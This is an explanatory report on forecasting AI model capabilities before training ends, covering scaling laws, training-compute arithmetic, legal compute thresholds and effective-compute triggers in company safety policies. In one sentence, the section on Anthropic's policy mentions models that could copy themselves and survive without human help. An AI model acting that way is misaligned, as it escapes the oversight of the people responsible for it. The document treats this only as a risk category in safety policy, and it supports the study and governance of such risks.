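# Forecasting what an AI model will be able to do before its training is complete

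## What is known before, during and after a training run

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies build chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents on these models. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

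Capability forecasting means estimating what an AI model will be able to do before its training is complete. Developers want these forecasts because they can usually afford only one run at full size. Regulators want them because some precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, only help if they are in place during training. A developer can determine some facts about a model when it books the chips, but can learn others only by testing the finished model or watching how people use it.

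### The stages of building a model

| Stage | What the developer knows by the end of it | What it still has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model size, amount of data, training compute | Loss, benchmark scores, real-world use |
| Pretraining | Loss; scores of the base model | Scores after post-training, real-world use |
| Post-training and testing | Benchmark scores of the finished model | Abilities that no test covers, real-world use |
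| Release | Real-world use, including misuse | Uses that nobody has found yet |

Planning starts from a budget of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers often know this budget in advance, since they know how many chips they have and how long they want to use them. What remains is to divide the budget between a bigger model and more text. Developers settle that by training small models and extrapolating. Before it built Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, Meta's Llama team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, trained a series of models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, none of them on more than 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating to a budget almost 4,000 times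 larger gave an ideal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta went with 405 billion. (This is an old model by now. It ranked 2nd of 67 at its release, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, from a research group that tracks AI models, now has it 169th of 248. But Meta described its training in unusual detail.)

During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The developer watches the loss, the model's average prediction error, fall during the run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the early part of this curve can be used to roughly predict the loss after much longer training, so the uncertainty about the final loss shrinks week by week. The developer can also save a copy of the unfinished model and test it. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

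A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training makes it more reliable and can improve its other abilities, so a forecast that covers only the base model leaves out much of what the finished model can do. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama over several rounds on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, added tool use, and saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and took 14% in the largest case that they knew of among general-purpose models. Those percentages predate reasoning models, which get far more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

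After training, testers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share the model gets right. Llama 3.1 405B got 96.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 51.1% on GPQA, a set of much harder graduate-level ones. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Heim and Koessler warn that a slight change of prompt can change a result a great deal, and that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Laboratory tests don't measure how many people will use the model after release, or the harm those users will do or suffer.

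### Why a developer can set training compute in advance

Training compute follows from two numbers that the developer picks, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues made a more detailed count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's figure.

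For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta published.

Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N has to be the number of active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 30 times too high.

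A second way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives training compute as the product of the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

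The two methods can be compared on Llama 3.1 405B. The model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Nvidia lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that Meta used. Meta's chips ran at 38 to 43% of that peak. At 41%, the total is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a fifth more than 6ND gives. About half of the gap seems to come from operations that the rule ignores, mainly those that compare tokens with one another, since Nvidia's count for this model, per sequence of 8,192 tokens, is 9% higher than 6ND. The rest could be chip time lost to breakdowns, since Meta logged more than 400 interruptions. A discrepancy of a fifth is small in this field compared with the differences between models, as Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama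 2.

Developers also use the same arithmetic to plan a run in advance. Meta ran up to 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion operations per second each. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take 67 days, which anyone who had seen the plan could have calculated before training began.

A model's training compute depends on which operations are counted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry association of AI developers, leaves out discarded branches of a model and any operations that a developer repeats only to save memory. Training compute counted this way describes the finished model and can be well below what the whole project used.

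Outsiders can estimate training compute much less accurately than the developer can. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of 3 either way, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports, accurate to within a factor of about 31. When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns researchers to exclude those estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

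### Loss and the Chinchilla formula

A developer measures loss by running the model on text that was not in its training data. At each position, the developer records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes the negative natural logarithm, −ln p. The loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average of these values over all tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The value for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50% and 4.6 if the probability was 1%, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

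Loss is the one measure of quality that developers can forecast with an equation. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that it falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a fitted curve is known as a scaling law. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses that now goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

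L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, still call this the most widely used form.

E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text, however much they know. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, even one that has learned everything it can hold. Doubling the parameters reduces this penalty by about 21%. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, and doubling the tokens reduces it by about 18%. As parameters and tokens increase, both penalties shrink towards zero, ever more slowly, while E stays constant.

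Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The size penalty comes to 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.08 and the data penalty to 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.16, so

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

after rounding at the end. A loss of 1.94 is what a model would get if it gave each correct token a probability of about one in seven.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used roughly the same compute as Chinchilla but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives Gopher a smaller size penalty (0.05) and a larger data penalty (0.25), bringing the total loss to 1.99. Making Gopher bigger would have helped little, because with 300 billion tokens the formula gives even an infinitely large model a loss of about 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's. Predicting the loss therefore requires knowing how the developer divided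 the compute between N and D, as well as the total, C.

The constants depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so each developer has to fit its own from its own small runs. Kaplan and colleagues said that their constants have no fundamental meaning. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula gets less accurate the further one extrapolates.

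### Effective compute

Effective compute is the training compute that an older reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model with a new method, and the older method would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the "compute multiplier" is 3.

Training compute and effective compute are easy to confuse because both are measured in FLOP. Training compute is an input that the developer chooses. Effective compute depends on which models count as equally good, so it has to be inferred from a trained model's loss or benchmark results. Heim and Koessler likewise note that a developer usually knows training compute before development but can determine effective compute only after analysing the model's performance. Small experiments may well give the developer a good estimate of the multiplier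 in advance, but an effective compute figure based on that estimate is still a forecast of the model's quality, with the same uncertainty as any other such forecast.

### Three kinds of forecast

People who say that AI progress is predictable, and people who say that it isn't, are often talking about different forecasts.

Loss is the easiest thing to forecast. It is a single number that changes smoothly, and developers can measure it on small models at low cost and extrapolate with a formula. But few people care about loss for its own sake. The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about 0.06 on the formula's scale, and a reader could not predict from the formula that Chinchilla would beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

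An accurate forecast of loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of benchmark scores, because the share of tasks a model gets right often changes irregularly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply (the "emergent" abilities). Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models improved along a smooth curve while another group's went up and down. Most of these results came from small models, so the 39% doesn't estimate how often forecasts for leading models would succeed.

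The 2026 paper by Lourie, Cho and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer may therefore know that its next model will have the same abilities as any other model with a loss of 1.94 on that data, but not know what those abilities are, because nobody has built such a model yet.

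If nobody has tested for an ability, there are no scores from smaller models to extrapolate from. This was recently true of many of the abilities that worry governments most. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, dated the first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities to 2023. Without scores, forecasters have to rely on expert judgement, and Heim and Koessler took the wide disagreement among forecasters as a sign that such forecasts were still highly unreliable. These forecasts are also hard to check afterwards, because when testers don't find an ability, the model may lack it or they may not have found the prompt that brings it out.

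## Legal thresholds based on training compute

A law that requires a developer to protect a model from theft during training has to identify that model before anyone can test it. The developer already has a figure for training compute by then, so lawmakers in the EU and the US have written rules for models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler list several other reasons for choosing compute. It is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without learning anything secret about the model. Compute rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares universities and small companies. The threshold is also fairly hard to evade, since training with less compute usually produces a worse model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025), a law journal article,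 gives a similar list and adds that courts could use training compute even without a formal threshold, for example when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

### The rules and their status

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
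| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these in advance, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have them when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware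 it runs on.

Under Article 52(1), the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A training plan can therefore be enough to trigger the duty. The Act's preamble explains that developers allocate compute well ahead, so they can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. They can base the estimate on the hardware or on the model's architecture, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by less than that (4.5 × 10^25 against 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), and both are well above the EU threshold.

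A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can use other grounds, such as the number of users, to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. It can also change the threshold without a new law. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

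The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned training above that level, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, and Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

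The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have used it, but a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, counting both the compute it has used and the compute it intends to use. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

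New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released expert recommendations that the state impose safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of training, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this cap would limit how much compute a company may use for AI research done by AIs. A company could exceed such a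 cap without training a large model, because the cap would not measure the training compute of any one model. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7.

### Which operations count

Two developers could train identical models and report different amounts of training compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run.

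Recomputation is one source of disagreement about how to count training compute. To save memory, a developer can discard the intermediate results from processing a token and calculate them again later. If it repeats all of that processing, the total rises by a third, from 6N operations per token to 8N, where N is the number of parameters. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule would then take about 1.07 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. It would stay below the threshold under the Frontier Model Forum's method, which excludes repeated operations.

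A training run's FLOP count also depends on its number format. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and operations in both formats count equally toward the thresholds. Two runs on the same chips for the same number of days can therefore differ twofold in FLOP.

Post-training used to take too little compute to matter much, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against counting it toward legal thresholds. They wrote that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, that fine-tuning adds little to it, and that other companies fine-tune the same model so often that the total would need repeated recounting. But the AI Act's preamble counts compute used for anything "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

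Reasoning models have weakened the case for leaving post-training out of the compute count. In a 2025 post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted. By 2025, the compute for reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems step by step, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount in well under a year. Reasoning training also makes the total harder to know in advance, because a developer can wait until it has seen the base model to decide how much reinforcement learning to do.

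Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, and generating it also takes compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, this compute equaled about 25% of the pretraining budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. The AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Some developers, including the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2, also use models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. It is unclear how much of the compute this takes belongs in the total. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also use substantial compute that existing rules generally leave out.

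Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Rules that count only the compute used to train the student can miss a model that got most of its ability from a teacher trained with far more compute than the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

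Laws that regulate models by training compute also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, with a new company responsible for it. SB 1047 set this threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines set it at a third of the original model's training compute, so a company that adapted Llama 3.1 405B would need to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it took on a provider's duties. The Commission's threshold is lenient, given how much smaller modifications can improve a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, using about a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. Another company could have made the same modification without reaching the Commission's threshold.

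Plans can also change during training. A developer may keep training if the loss is still falling, and a run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the American threshold if it continues about 11% longer. The developer may also return to an old base model months later and pretrain it further. Since SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications together with that of the original run, a series of modest updates could turn an exempt model into a frontier model.

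Heim and Koessler didn't think the exact counting method was critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a third more operations amounts to only about ten weeks of growth. But their reasoning depends on leading models quickly passing the threshold and going on to far exceed it, and in 2026 Anthropic reported that many of its models had not reached it.

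### How much compute the 2026 Claude models used

Developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute, so outsiders have to guess. One public estimate put Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, at around 10^27 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, an outside analysis, also describes a larger training run as a likely reason for the model's jump in ability. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, used the same figure for leading models in general. On November 30 he criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was 100 times too low to describe those models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

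Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That makes it roughly comparable with a total calculated California's way. The EU's total could be higher, since it also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

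The disclosure covers "most" models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", but doesn't list them, so it doesn't show how much compute Mythos used. Anthropic released many models in 2026, and small ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 count towards "most" as much as large ones. The statement would still be true if Mythos Preview had used 10^27 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of AI models from chip supplies and prices, thinks the Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

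Even an informed outsider's estimate of training compute can be far off. Nesov initially estimated that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models on 3 × 10^26 FLOP, corresponding to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the disclosure, he cut the chip estimate to about 25,000 and changed his assumption about the number format. Together, these changes lower the compute estimate about fourfold, to below 10^26 FLOP. A regulator relying on his first estimate would have wrongly classified the models as above the 10^26 threshold.

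The consequences of a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depend on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. Under SB 53, a company that has started training even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But it must publish reports only on its frontier models, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP isn't one, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but another developer in the same position could legally publish nothing.

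Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without slowing its research and without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Such a company would never become a frontier developer under California's definition, whatever its revenue, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

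Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, so the disclosure supports its own lobbying. The disclosure also weakens Sacks's objection, because 10^25 is a hundredth of the compute used to train a 10^27 FLOP model but more than a tenth of what most Claude models of 2026 used. Sacks still has a point about costs, because the lower threshold would cover many models that are far from the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, now an old model, used almost four times that much compute, and the EU's threshold applies to it. Some of the models that set records in 2026 fall below the American threshold.

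### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Supporters of thresholds claim only that compute is a rough measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safety measures the model needs. If the model is harmless, the developer only has to do some paperwork and an evaluation. Some precautions, such as security during training, can't wait for the results, so regulators can require them based on compute and lift them later. Pistillo and colleagues agree, and want every threshold to include a way to update it. They accept that abilities can appear suddenly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could do almost no arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

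In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Newer models regularly outperform much larger old ones. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. By the 6ND rule, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute.

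Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They argue that better algorithms make a threshold less effective only gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust it. They also see reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if models above it turn out to be harmless or if cheaper chips allow small companies to reach it.

Even gradual algorithmic progress quickly weakens a fixed compute threshold, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that progress in language-model algorithms is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate had held from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. That is half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Since the order, California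 and New York have both adopted the same 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 does, however, require the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

In their joint post, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers describe a harder problem. If better pretraining algorithms were the only change, they write, governments could update the threshold. But an operation used for reasoning training can add far more ability than one used for further pretraining, and nobody yet knows how to weigh the different kinds. Some improvements require no training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and other software. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would still count every operation equally and ignore gains from tools.

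These writers still want regulators to consider compute, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. They would use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny and combine it with tests of the finished model, or instead regulate particular uses of AI or whole organisations. Regulating organisations seems the most direct answer to Kaplan's disclosure, because a leading developer would then have the same duties whether its latest model took 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute could still help identify leading developers. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

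The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would restrict AI development by monitoring large chip clusters. If training a frontier model takes less compute, a secret project is easier to hide, and backslashN called the news "really bad" for such plans. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. In his example, Anthropic's Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. His numbers are guesses, but his reply holds as long as dangerous abilities need more compute than a secret project could assemble unnoticed. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount they need.

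Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute better guides to risk than training compute. But all three are much harder to measure, and capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a basis for common limits. Developers can measure it sooner, but only once the training run is under way.

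## Effective compute as a trigger in company safety policies

Companies that write their own safety rules have the same difficulty as lawmakers, because some precautions have to be in place before training ends. Tests for dangerous abilities can take weeks, so a developer needs a rule for when to run them. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tied their tests to growth in effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as training compute. Anthropic has since dropped that rule, and OpenAI now chooses what to test on a different basis.

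### The 4x, 2x and 6x triggers

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine could offer. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until the company's security could probably stop criminals from stealing it.

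Anthropic committed to testing "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, so that it would notice a level 3 model in time. A run ending at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model would need one round of tests roughly a quarter of the way through and another at the end. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a test showed warning signs before its security measures were ready, the company would pause training. If the model turned out to be past level 3 already, staff would lock down access to its parameters and executives would consider deleting them.

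Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval. Staff would test models before, during and after training, including whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI defined neither term. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

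How often these triggers fire depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes a rough estimate for leading models between 2018 and 2024. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and post-training improvements perhaps another 3-fold, which makes 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year in total. The first two numbers come from Epoch AI's research and the third is an informal guess. Without post-training, the total is about 12-fold. At a growth rate of g per year, a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln g years, which gives these intervals:

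| Trigger | Company | Months between tests, without post-training gains | Months between tests, with post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4x | Anthropic | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 6x | Google DeepMind | 8.7 | 6.0 |

These are averages for the whole industry. A single company's models improve in jumps, and one big jump could set off any of the three triggers.

### How to measure effective compute

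In its first policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". It planned to track this through a measure such as loss on a test set. The 2025 version has a more exact definition, in which a K-fold increase is an improvement in a pretrained model's performance "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question, but the definition implies a procedure:

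1. Choose a reference method, with a fixed design and fixed training data, and set aside some text for measuring loss.
2. Train models of several sizes with the reference method, and fit a curve of loss against training compute.
3. Train the new model and measure its loss on the same text.
4. Find the point where the reference curve has that loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.
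5. Divide the effective compute by the training compute that the new model actually used. The result is the compute multiplier.

As an example, take the Chinchilla formula as the reference curve, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A budget of C then pays for √(C/120) parameters, and the formula gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the reference method |
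|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.851 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.835 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.821 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1.808 |

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 10^25 FLOP, using better methods, and measures a loss of 1.821. The reference method would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP and its compute multiplier is 4.

If the last model the company tested used the reference method and also took 10^25 FLOP, the 4x trigger is met even though training compute hasn't grown. A law based on training compute would treat the two models alike.

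The result is very sensitive to small errors in loss because the reference curve is so flat at this scale. Quadrupling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.03. If the new model's loss were 0.01 higher, the multiplier would be 2.4, and if it were 0.01 lower, the multiplier would be 6.8. So a developer can forecast loss to within about half a percent and still not know whether its next model will set off a 4x trigger.

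Errors in the reference curve matter just as much. Developers don't want to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with an outdated method just to extend the curve, so they have to extrapolate it from smaller runs. The losses of the reference models and the new model are also comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

### Why the measurement has to wait for the model

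Before the run, a developer can complete every step that concerns the reference method, but it does not yet know the new model's loss. It can estimate this loss by testing the new methods in small runs, calculating the multiplier there, and assuming the same multiplier will hold at full size.

That assumption is right only if the new method's advantage stays the same as compute grows. The multiplier grows if the new method's loss falls faster with scale than the old one's, and shrinks if it falls more slowly.

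DeepMind's move from Gopher to Chinchilla shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the reference method always uses 300 billion training tokens, as Gopher did, and puts any extra compute into a bigger model. The new method uses 20 tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula, the multiplier of the new method is as follows:

| Training compute of the new method (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
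| 2.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10^22 | 1.2 |
| 10^23 | 2.0 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.0 |
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | No finite value |

At the smallest size in the table, the two methods are identical, because 20 tokens per parameter comes to 300 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's size, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, because it has too little text to learn from. A developer who measured a multiplier of 1.2 at 5 × 10^22 FLOP and relied on it for a run 12 times as large would have badly underestimated the new method's advantage. This is an extreme case, because the old method never gets more data. But a leading company really did make this change, and small runs alone could have made it look unimportant.

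Developers also combine many improvements in one model. If three changes each give a multiplier of 1.6 when tested separately, and their effects are independent, together they give 1.6³ ≈ 4.1. But if two changes fix the same weakness, the second adds less. If each multiplier is 10% lower in combination, the total is only 1.44³ ≈ 3.0, and the model doesn't reach a 4x trigger that the developer expected it to reach. Some changes might also help each other, which would push the total above 4.1. The developer could test the combination in a small run, but would still have to assume that the multiplier holds at full size.

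Post-training causes a different problem because its gains come after pretraining and may not show up in the loss at all. Anthropic had no metric for these gains in 2025, so it treated six months of accumulated improvements as reason enough for a full round of tests. Its first policy had a more optimistic rule, which classed a model as level 3 if it already had the dangerous abilities or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Reasoning training has made that limit look very low. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes is based on GPT-4o, scored 77% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

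A model's effective compute also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets from areas such as coding and science. A model might match six times the reference compute on coding text but only twice the reference compute on scientific text. With equal weights, the average on a logarithmic scale is an increase of about 3.5x, which is too small to require a test. With two thirds of the weight on coding, the same model's increase is about 4.2x, which is large enough to require one.

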